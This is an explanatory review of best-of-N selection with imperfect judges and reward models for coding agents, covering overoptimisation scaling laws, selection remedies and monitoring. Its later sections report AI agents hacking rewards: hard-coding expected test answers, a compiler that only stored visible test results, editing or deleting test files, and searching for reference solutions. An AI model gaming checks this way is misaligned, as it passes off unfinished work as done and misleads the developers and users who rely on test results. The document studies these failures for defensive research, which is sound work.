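*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares the way a judge overrates the candidate it picks to the "winner's curse" in auctions. When several bidders estimate what an item is worth, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it and pays too much, even if the bids are right on average. Similarly, a judge's scores can be right on average across all candidates and still be too high for most of those it ranks first.

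The winning score is therefore usually too high for the candidate's actual quality. That quality may or may not fall as N grows, depending on the kind of errors the judge makes.

### Random errors reduce the gain

Suppose that quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions with the same variance. If a candidate scores 2 points above average, the best estimate is that 1 point comes from quality and 1 from error. In general, the share of a high score that reflects quality is

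Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and show that almost the same formula holds for errors of any shape if they stay within a narrow range. The table applies the formula to best-of-N with equal variances. The units are standard deviations of quality, and an average candidate has a quality of 0.

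| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

At every N, half of the gain in the judge's score is a real gain in quality, and quality never falls. With a noisier judge, whose errors have four times the variance of quality, only a fifth of the gain would be real, but adding candidates would still improve quality. Quality would fall only if the judge made a different kind of error.

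### Errors that reverse the gain

The judge's errors may have heavier tails than quality, so that huge errors are much more common than huge differences in quality. With enough candidates, the highest score then almost always goes to one that the judge has hugely overrated. If error is unrelated to quality, that candidate is on average no better than one picked at random, so the benefit of selection disappears. Selection does worse than a random choice only if the judge systematically overrates candidates that are worse than average.

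Such errors can be rare and still decide the outcome. Suppose one patch in 100 hides a bug and comes with such a convincing summary that the judge gives it the top score. The judge ranks all the other patches perfectly, and 30% of those are correct. Its AUC is about 0.99. The system submits a correct patch only if the pool contains at least one correct patch and none of the misleading ones, so

selected success = 0.99^N × (1 − 0.7^N).

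| Candidates | Selected success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

The success rate peaks at ten candidates. With 256, the pool nearly always contains a misleading patch, and the system submits it. The calculation is the same whether or not the agent meant the summary to mislead.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold model

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. It marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked the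 winners' gold scores. The answers were replies to chat-style instructions, so the study did not test code.

Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of submitted answers has moved from the model's ordinary answers. For best-of-N it is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

If all the answers the model could give are ranked by proxy score, a single sampled answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile u between 0 and 1. The best of N falls below u only if all N answers do, which has probability u^N, so the winner's density at u is N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence of best-of-N from ordinary sampling is the average of the logarithm of this density over winning answers. The average of ln u for the winner is −1/N, so the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

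The formula assumes that no two answers tie. It doesn't depend on how good the judge is, since choosing by a meaningless score moves the distribution just as far as choosing by an accurate one.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over a single answer closely followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement fades and reverses. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. The next table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

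| Candidates | KL | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near its peak because KL grows only with the logarithm of N. Sampling 16 candidates achieves 90% of the best possible gain, and going well past the peak loses little of that gain. But the best N depends heavily on the judge. If β doubles to 0.5, the best N drops from about 148 to about 6, and the largest gain halves.

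In the experiments, larger proxy models had a lower β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A stronger generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both.

Independent normal errors can't produce a decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They inferred this explanation from the shape of the curves and did not test it separately. The gold model is also a reward model, so the experiments can't detect flaws that it shares with the proxies.

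### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and everything the system knows about it comes from M comparisons between pairs of answers. The average gain can then be at most

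σ × √(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Selecting harder raises the limit only until KL reaches the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. Below that point, the limit is close to what selection can achieve. For 64 candidates it is 2.52σ, and the earlier table shows that a perfect judge achieves 2.34σ. The theory describes the largest gain that the data can support, so it doesn't predict how fast quality falls when a system selects too hard.

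The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, they recorded the gain at the best N. In the main experiment, with the smallest proxy, the formula a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a formula in which the gain grows with √M. The pattern also held after the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

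This law implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) from 2.5 to 3.6, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A formula based on ln M would require only 150 million. It fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well, but did significantly worse for the two larger proxies. Extrapolations this far beyond the data are therefore uncertain.

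About a third of the prompts involved coding, but the gold model scored those answers without running the code. The results therefore show how well small judges can reproduce a large judge's scores for code, which may not reflect whether the code works.

### More candidates and a judge for coding agents

*SWE-RM* reports a more direct test for code. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team trained five versions of one judge, using 500, 2,000, 5,000, 25,000 and 100,000 agent trajectories. Each version read a trajectory and its patch and produced the usual YES/NO score. They made 32 attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified and measured how often the highest-scoring attempt solved the task as N, the number of attempts to choose from, increased to 32.

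As N grew, judges trained on more than 20,000 trajectories generally made better selections, but success could fall with judges trained on fewer than 5,000. *SWE-RM* gives an explanation close to the one Gao and colleagues gave for chat answers. A larger pool is more likely to contain a trajectory unlike those in the training data, and a single wrong patch with a mistakenly high score can be selected over a correct one. The researchers did not report checking whether such patches caused the drop in success.

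With 32 candidates, KL is only about 2.5, compared with 10 in the largest experiment by Gao and colleagues. If the judge is weak, the values of N that coding agents normally use are not guaranteed to be safe. Increasing the training set from 25,000 to 100,000 trajectories improved selection only a little.

The final judge, also called SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. The researchers trained it on about 100,000 trajectories by Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, and used each task's hidden tests to label them. They left out tasks that no attempt had solved, since many of those had unfair tests or vague descriptions.

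The judge's context length also mattered. A trajectory that exceeds it gets no score, so the system can't select it even if its patch is correct.

| Maximum length in tokens (fragments of text) | Trajectories the judge could score | Selected success, 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

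The next table compares SWE-RM with earlier selectors on 32 attempts by each of three agents.

| Selector | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 37.2% | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless tests | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE tests | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym judge | 41.6% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE judge | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
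| SWE-RM | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

All the earlier selectors helped the weakest agent, but with the strongest agent, three of the four did worse than a single attempt. Those three solved 4 to 10 fewer of the 500 tasks, so chance may explain some of the shortfalls. The comparison reports results only for 32 candidates, so it doesn't show whether these selectors would have done better with fewer. Limits on how much the judges can read may also have hurt the results, since the SWE-Gym judge can read only 32,000 tokens and the DeepSWE judge 76,000.

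SWE-RM did better than both sets of tests for every agent. The researchers did not run DeepSWE's hybrid rule on these candidates, so this doesn't show that a judge alone is better than a hybrid score. They also did not report coverage, so we can't tell how much of the possible gain SWE-RM achieved.

Overall AUC again predicted poorly how well a judge would select. On Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts, the SWE-Gym judge and SWE-RM had similar AUCs, 0.752 and 0.768, but the attempts chosen by the SWE-Gym judge succeeded 65.4% of the time and those chosen by SWE-RM 74.6%.

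### The same judges as training rewards

Two judges that select about equally well can also differ in how well they work as rewards for reinforcement learning. SWE-RM compares an early judge, A, which raised success by 4.7 points through selection, with another, B, which raised it by 4.5. When each judge's scores served as the reward, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

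Selection depends only on which candidate ranks highest, but training uses the score of every attempt. The algorithm in these experiments makes the behaviour in an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average for the same task, and less likely if it is below. The table gives invented scores for four attempts at one task.

| Attempt | Correct? | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
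| 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 3 | no | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 4 | no | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Both judges select attempt 1. In training, however, judge B would discourage the correct attempt 2 and encourage the wrong attempt 3.

The real judge A ordered attempts better than B, with an AUC of 0.764 compared with 0.669. It was also better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.077 compared with 0.210. The researchers calculated this error by sorting scores into ten ranges and averaging the gaps between each range's average score and its share of correct attempts. They conclude that training requires both good ordering and good calibration. Because A was better on both measures, the comparison can't show how much each one mattered. Subtracting the task's average also cancels any error that raises all the scores for a task equally, so B's poor ordering may have hurt training more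 than its poor calibration.

Calibration had little effect on selection. When the researchers changed the ratio of successful to failed trajectories in the training data from 2:1 to 1:8, the calibration error on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash rose from 0.080 to 0.349, but the success rate of the selected attempts fell only from 62.0% to 60.2%.

The final training runs combined SWE-RM's score with hidden test results. A successful attempt received 1 plus the judge's score, a failed one received the score alone, and an unfinished one received the score minus 0.5. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, passing the tests was never worth less than failing them, and the judge's score ranked attempts with the same result. An agent trained with this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt, compared with 51.8% with tests alone. Using only the judge's score gave faster early progress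 but a weaker final result.

### Stopping at a finite N

The simplest remedy for over-optimisation is to generate fewer candidates. Khalaf and colleagues give an example in which the best number can be calculated exactly. Let x be a candidate's percentile in the judge's ranking, and let its true quality be proportional to x^12 × (1 − x), scaled to have a maximum of 1. Quality then rises up to about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The average quality of the best of N is

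N / (0.0294 × (N + 12) × (N + 13)).

This is 0.19 for one candidate and 0.50 for four, and it peaks at 0.68 for 12 or 13. It then falls to 0.37 for 64 and 0.03 for 1,000.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the curve of true quality against N has at most one turning point, so quality can only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem is too general as stated. It holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the judge's score rises, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose that the candidates between the judge's 50th and 90th percentiles are correct, along with the top 0.1%, and all the others are wrong. The highest-scoring candidate is then correct 40% of the time with one candidate, 60% with four, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000, so the curve turns twice. Without the condition on average quality, a developer who finds a peak at small N can't assume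 that it is the highest one.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the peak using a sample of answers with known true quality. It converts the judge's scores to percentiles and searches for the N at which a small increase no longer changes the average quality of the winner. If r(u) is the true quality at percentile u, this is the N for which

∫ r(u) × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

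The calibration is needed only once, but it requires the true scores that the judge was meant to replace. For code, developers could get these scores from past tasks with reliable hidden tests. If only a few values of N are practical, they could skip the equation and measure how often the selected program succeeds at each N.

### Softening the choice

Another remedy is to keep all the candidates but choose among them less strictly. Soft best-of-N selects one candidate at random, with each candidate's probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If λ is 0, every candidate is equally likely, and if λ is very large, the highest score nearly always wins. With λ = 10 and scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, the probabilities are about 62%, 37% and 1%.

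Softening helps when correct patches are common and misleading ones are rare. In the earlier example with one misleading patch in 100, strict selection among 64 patches succeeds 53% of the time. A simple form of softening is to pick at random from the ten highest-scoring patches. This would succeed about 94% of the time, because there are usually more than ten correct patches and, on average, fewer than one of the top ten is misleading. On a harder task where only 5% of the non-misleading patches are correct, the pool contains about three correct patches, so a random choice from the top ten succeeds about 32% of the time, compared with about 51% for strict selection.

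Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many candidates and submits the highest-scoring one. It has only one setting, the average number of candidates, whereas soft best-of-N has two. If the judge's scores are uniformly distributed, the method's KL divergence is at most 0.007 above the minimum possible for the same average score. This result is about the judge's score, so the method doesn't prevent over-optimisation unless the developer also chooses the average number of candidates well.

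The researchers first tested these methods on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They gave the judge the true scores for most summaries but reversed the order of the top-scoring ones. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% higher true quality than strict selection from around 50 candidates onward.

A more realistic test used small judges trained on the preferences of a larger reward model, with 12,600 answers to each chat-style instruction. In some runs, over-optimisation reduced true quality, and a well-chosen N or λ avoided the decline. In runs where higher judge scores went with lower true quality throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which gives the judge's score no weight. The conference version of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also reports benefits on mathematics and reasoning tasks.

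### A solvable model of an imperfect judge

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) studies N and the strictness of selection together in a setup simple enough to solve mathematically, where the task is to predict a number. A trained model's guesses scatter around its own prediction, and the judge gives higher scores to guesses closer to its own target, which may be wrong.

Suppose the right answer is 10, the model's guesses average 8 with a standard deviation of 2, and the judge gives higher scores to guesses closer to 14. With four guesses, the one nearest 14 is about 10 on average, because the judge's error happens to offset the model's. With 64 guesses, the selected one is about 12.6 on average, and with a very large number it gets close to 14. Selecting with this judge helps at first because it moves the choice up towards 10, but a larger N moves it past 10.

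Halder and Pehlevan found that more samples always help if the judge's target is close enough to the truth. If it is far off, the best N can be finite. For a fixed N, there can also be a best selection temperature (1/λ), which is lower for better judges. When selection is soft, a judge whose target is slightly beyond the right answer can be more useful than one whose target is exactly right, because it can correct for the trained model's predictions being biased towards zero.

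In slides for the 2026 ICML conference, Halder and Pehlevan extend the analysis to other tasks and judges. Very soft selection helps if higher-scoring candidates tend to have smaller errors. There can be a finite best N or temperature if the judge's scores also vary more among bad candidates than among good ones. Some bad candidates then score far too high, and strict selection picks them.

To check these predictions, the researchers had Llama 3 8B answer grade-school math questions and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model judge the answers. There was a best N and a best temperature, as the theory suggests, though the researchers describe the agreement as only qualitative. With a much better judge that checks each step of the reasoning, the failure rate fell as a power of N. The exponent was 0.187 for Llama, so doubling N removed about 12% of the remaining failures. For a small DeepSeek model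 it was 0.063, so doubling removed only about 4%.

### Remedies for code

The experiments on soft selection, HedgeTune and the solvable model used summaries, chat answers, mathematics and reasoning questions. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes another method that combines several generators and reward models and sets their weights using a small set of examples with known answers. The combination kept improving with more samples, but the tests covered mathematics and questions about images. How well these methods work for patches is therefore uncertain. Softening the selection is riskier for patches than for chat answers because the pool may contain only one or two correct patches.

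The improvements in *SWE-RM*, by contrast, come from tests on coding agents. They make the judge more reliable by training it on more trajectories and letting it read longer inputs. The method still always picks the candidate with the highest score.

Running tests also limits the harm from an overrated patch, because a high judge score can't make up for failing a test that another finalist passes. In the R2E-Gym rule, however, the judge chooses the finalists and breaks ties, and both steps favour overrated patches. If the number of finalists stays at four while N grows, the choice of finalists becomes more selective. If one patch in 100 is overrated, a pool of 400 would contain four on average, enough to fill every finalist place before the system runs any tests. Increasing the number of finalists along with N would leave room for correct patches, but the system would have to test more patches.

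## When candidates exploit the checks

A wrong patch can rank first because a test missed its error, because a judge overrated it, or because the agent worked on passing the check instead of fixing the bug. Researchers call all three "reward hacking", so two studies that each report a rate of reward hacking may have counted different things.

### Three things called reward hacking

| | Why the candidate scores well | What it might look like for the SymPy bug | What helps |
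|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The tests don't cover the case it gets wrong | The patch fixes the reported input and breaks one that no test covers | More thorough tests |
| Overrating | The judge's error happens to be large and positive, and selection favours such errors | The judge ranks a tidy but wrong patch above 63 others | A better judge, or fewer candidates |
| Exploit | The agent used its knowledge of the check, or its access to it, to get the score without doing the task | The patch recognises the tested input and returns the expected answer | Hiding and protecting the tests, and inspecting the trajectory |

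Only the exploit is reward hacking in the strict sense, which is getting a high score by exploiting how it is computed instead of doing the task. Many papers use the term more broadly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a more pessimistic form of Best-of-N, uses it for any over-optimisation, where optimising an imperfect score leads to high-scoring but poor answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, is closer to the strict sense and treats reward hacking as a special case of a false positive, in which the agent actively exploits something such as leaked information about the solution. Ordinary false positives arise passively, from gaps in the tests.

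A high score doesn't show a selector how the candidate earned it. The difference between an honest mistake and an exploit matters when a developer tries to fix the problem. Better test coverage catches more honest mistakes, because they pass only when the suite happens to miss them. An exploit targets the tests the agent can read, so adding more tests that the agent can also read may achieve little.

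A candidate that exploits the checks can still be correct. For example, an agent that copies the project's published fix submits a working patch. Passing a benchmark this way doesn't show skill, but the patch might still satisfy a programmer who needs the library fixed.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent sees a visible test fail, adds a special case for that input, and reports that it has fixed the bug, with nothing in its reasoning to suggest that it was trying to cheat. Its intentions are a poor basis for classifying the patch, because written reasoning is incomplete evidence of why an agent did something, and the code's behavior is easier to check. If the special case only returns the answer that the test expects, the patch is an exploit whatever the agent wrote, because its score comes from knowledge of the test. It is an honest mistake if the special case handles a real class of inputs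 but defines that class too narrowly.

Some cases fall between honest attempts and reward hacking. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark that gives agents easy opportunities to cheat on programming problems, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found programs that solved small inputs properly but returned a fixed guess for large ones. They call these heuristic solutions and count them as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, since such a program might be the agent's best effort at a problem it could not solve. They also describe an agent that "fixes" a test file so that it accepts every correct answer, which a user might welcome. Another agent deleted the test file after its program had passed, which was unexpected and undesirable but did not improve its score.

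Whether a patch counts as reward hacking can also depend on where the model got the fix. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counts deliberately searching for a later version of the code as reward hacking, but not remembering a fix from training data, even though both can produce the same patch.

### What selection adds

Training can teach a model to cheat, which best-of-N cannot do. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), one small Qwen model's rate of reward hacking on HumanEval rose from 3% to 38% after fine-tuning on synthetic data and then reinforcement learning on a task with an exploitable checker. HumanEval was not part of that training. When best-of-N is used with such a model, it favors candidates that score well, including any that do so by cheating.

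In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates, 20% are correct, 70% are wrong but don't exploit the tests, and 10% exploit them. If the tests accept 90% of the correct candidates, 5% of the other wrong ones and every exploit, then 180 correct candidates, 35 other wrong ones and 100 exploits pass. Exploits make up 32% of the 315 accepted candidates.

Now add a judge that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 50% of honest mistakes. The effect depends on how many exploits it accepts.

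| Kind of candidate | Share of the pool | Share of those passing the tests | Share passing tests and judge, if the judge accepts 20% of exploits | Same, if the judge accepts every exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 57% | 81% | 58% |
| Honestly wrong | 70% | 11% | 9% | 6% |
| Exploiting | 10% | 32% | 10% | 36% |

A judge that rejects most exploits cuts their share to 10%. One that accepts all of them raises it to 36%, because it removes only honest candidates. Even then, the share of correct candidates rises from 57% to 58%, so a developer who measured only selected success would see a small improvement and might miss the rise in exploits. The judge accepts about 83% of the honest candidates that pass the tests, counting both correct and wrong ones, so it reduces the share of exploits only if it accepts a smaller percentage of exploits.

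In general,

share of exploits after a check = share before × (acceptance rate of exploits / average acceptance rate).

For the tests in the example, this is 10% × 1/0.315, or 32%. The amplification goes from mild to severe as fewer candidates pass, but it can never exceed 1 divided by the average acceptance rate.

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one passes. If the system picks at random among those that pass and submits nothing when none do, it submits an exploit 10% of the time with one candidate, 25% with four and 32% with 16. Correct submissions rise proportionally, from 18% to 45% and then 57%.

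The figures are worse for hard tasks. If only 1% of the pool is correct, 10% are exploits and the rest are honest mistakes, then 65% of the candidates that pass the tests are exploits and 6% are correct. Exploits also seem to be more common on hard tasks. Gui gave a range of current coding models 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, in an environment with the answers removed. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer anyway, and the attempts were concentrated on the hardest tasks. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, reports that training reinforced a small model's exploits, probably because they were the only attempts that earned a reward when the model couldn't write a correct program. Under Best-of-N, those exploits would be the only candidates left to choose from.

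A faulty test makes this worse if the system submits whichever candidate passes the most tests. Suppose one of ten tests has the wrong expected output, so that honest programs pass at most nine, while an exploit passes all ten. The system then submits an exploit whenever the pool contains one, no matter how many correct programs are also in the pool. If each candidate independently has a 10% chance of being an exploit, the system submits one 34% of the time with four candidates and 81% of the time with 16.

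Agents seem to cheat more on problems with faulty tests. In EvilGenie, nine of the 154 problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded expected answers on four of those nine and on only one of the other 145. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on three of the nine and three of the 145.

### Visible and held-out tests

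*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a high score on visible tests overstates the quality of a program. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Held-out tests use several features together, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test might require both in one query. The paper calls the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate the "reward hacking gap".

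They ran Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent paired with several other models. An outer program used one of three strategies to choose which version of the code the agent should work on next. Linear search keeps revising the latest version. Autoresearch also revises a single sequence of versions but returns the one with the highest visible score. AIDE is a tree search that explores several branches and expands the version with the highest visible score.

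Nearly every combination scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. The gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points for Claude Code under all three strategies. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, which keeps the best visible scorer, and its best held-out score with tree search. OpenCode had its largest gap with tree search. Choosing by visible score therefore had no consistent effect across agents. Gaps were generally larger for weaker models and larger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

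In one run, Codex's task was to write a C compiler. At an early step, it wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version only stored the expected results of the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the tree search chose it because of its higher visible score. A Best-of-N system with both programs in its pool and the same tests would have made the same choice.

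Such deliberate exploits were rare, however. More often, the agent had built each feature separately, and the features failed when combined. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones for this reason. Zhao and colleagues say that this failure was not deliberate but still counts towards the gap. They argue that a program that met the specification would have no gap, because the specification requires the features to work together. The gap is therefore a good measure of how far the visible tests can mislead a selector, but a poor measure of cheating, because an honest agent of limited skill would leave a gap too.

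SpecBench includes a case study of another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision using a different and much larger test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The suite used in its development contained only valid programs, so this was an honest mistake rather than an attempt to exploit the tests.

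More demanding visible tests had mixed effects. On a database task, adding tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy the larger set of tests.

### When the search builds on its winners

An appendix to *SpecBench* describes an earlier study by the same group, which followed agents through 100 rounds of improving a program. On 43 tasks to speed up code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the public score without improving the private one. On ten algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%. The gap between the public and private success rates on the graphics tasks grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten rounds to 57.8 after 100.

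These percentages overstate cheating. The public score for the graphics tasks measured the speed of one component, while the private score measured the speed of a whole training job that used it, so a real speedup in the component might not noticeably speed up the job. The growth over time also doesn't apply directly to one-shot Best-of-N. This search builds each new version from one that scored well, so later versions inherit its exploits. Best-of-N candidates are independent, so the number of exploits grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. Both methods end by choosing the version that scores highest on an imperfect measure.

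The researchers also had the model review its own search history for signs of reward hacking. When it did this after each improvement in the public score, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the algorithm problems.

### Monitoring during training

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team monitored for exploits while training a coding agent. The reward came from tests that checked whether a patch solved the task. The team added a monitor that examined the agent's commands, network access and opened files in each trajectory for signs that it had looked for the answer. Such behaviour reduced the reward. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent searched recent trajectories for new kinds of shortcut, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

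The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no sign of an exploit | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, flagged by the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Clean solutions rose by about 20 points while the total pass rate fell by nearly eight. The test results alone would have suggested that the monitor made the agent worse. Some of the flagged patches may well have been correct, since an agent that copies the right fix passes the tests. The penalty and the measurement both came from the same monitor, so any exploit it missed would count as clean.

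In this result, monitored training changed how often the agent cheated. Best-of-N can't change that rate, but a selector could run the same kind of monitor on finished trajectories and drop the flagged ones before ranking the rest. Without monitored training, about 42% of the attempts that passed the tests were flagged, so this filter would have removed many of them. The Qwen team did not test the monitor for selection.

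*The Verification Horizon* also reports data from real trajectories that can be used to estimate the amplification. On the team's training tasks, 60.0% of attempts passed. Attempts in which the agent retrieved an existing solution made up 4.3% of the total and passed 72.3% of the time, so keeping only passing attempts would raise their share to 5.2%. Attempts that overfitted the visible tests were more common, at 30%, but only 51.6% of them passed, so the same filter would lower their share to about 26%. The amplification is small here because honest attempts also pass often and the tests were hidden. Visible tests would favour the overfitted patches more. The calculation also pools easy and hard tasks, whereas a selector compares attempts at one task.

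### Attempts that the checks caught

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, looked for exploits in much longer tasks. Their 20 tasks include rewriting large programs in another language and building working copies of commercial products, with time limits of two to ten hours. They tested 13 agent-model combinations five times on each task, for 1,300 runs. A language model then helped examine every trajectory and gave each one a suspicion score.

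In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit. In 10.2% (132 runs), the submitted work contained a clear attempt to bypass the checks, but none of these attempts earned a reward. Before release, the researchers had used an adversarial agent to search each task for ways to pass without doing the work, and had revised the tasks where it succeeded. They also restricted what agents could do during a run and checked the results afterwards for signs of cheating.

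The zero does not rule out exploits, because the audit could find only those that left a trace in the trajectory or set off one of the checks. It would count an exploit that did neither as a legitimate success, so Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

Bypass rates differed greatly between models. Over 200 runs each, 26.0% of GPT-5.5's submissions and 22.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's contained a bypass, compared with 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's. If those rates were the same on every task, a pool of four candidates would contain at least one submission with a bypass 70% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 2% of the time for Opus 4.7. The true figure for GPT-5.5 is lower because attempts clustered on certain tasks.

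These were single attempts graded by a strict verifier, with no selector involved. A submission that failed a check for cheating got a final reward of zero, but it could still pass most of the other tests, so a selector that only counts passes might rank it highly. A selector therefore has to reject any candidate that fails a check for cheating, however many other tests it passes.

### With and without selection

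*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines whether selection increases reward hacking. At each turn, one model proposes four or eight actions, a stronger model reads them and picks one, and the agent carries out only that action. The paper tests two proposing models and two selecting models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, with four runs per task. Selection raised the number of passing runs in every setting. For example, when Qwen3.6-35B made eight proposals and Kimi-K3 selected among them, passing runs rose from 169 to 207.

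They then had an agent examine all 2,300 passing runs for reward hacking.

| | Passing runs | Flagged as reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 430 | 4 (0.9%) |
| Selection among four actions | 931 | 9 (1.0%) |
| Selection among eight actions | 939 | 4 (0.4%) |

Selection did not noticeably change the rate, but with only 17 cases in total, the experiment could have missed a moderate change. In one run, the selecting model itself chose the shortcut. The task was ambiguous, and the model picked an action that searched the benchmark's public files for the expected answer, reasoning that they probably defined it. On later turns, it kept choosing actions that led to the reference solution. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a selector rating actions only by progress can favour such shortcuts.

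The result is reassuring about judges that read proposed actions, but it is weaker evidence about choosing finished programs by their test results. The selecting model had no test scores for the proposed actions, so exploits mostly lacked the advantage they have in the worked example, where they pass tests more often than honest work does.

### The judge as a second check

A judge can detect exploits that tests miss, such as a program that contains a list of expected answers. EvilGenie compared judging with two other ways of detecting exploits. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and gave the agent the rest in files it could edit. They flagged a submission if it passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, if the agent had altered the test files, or if a language model judged the final program to be cheating. A person reviewed the flagged cases.

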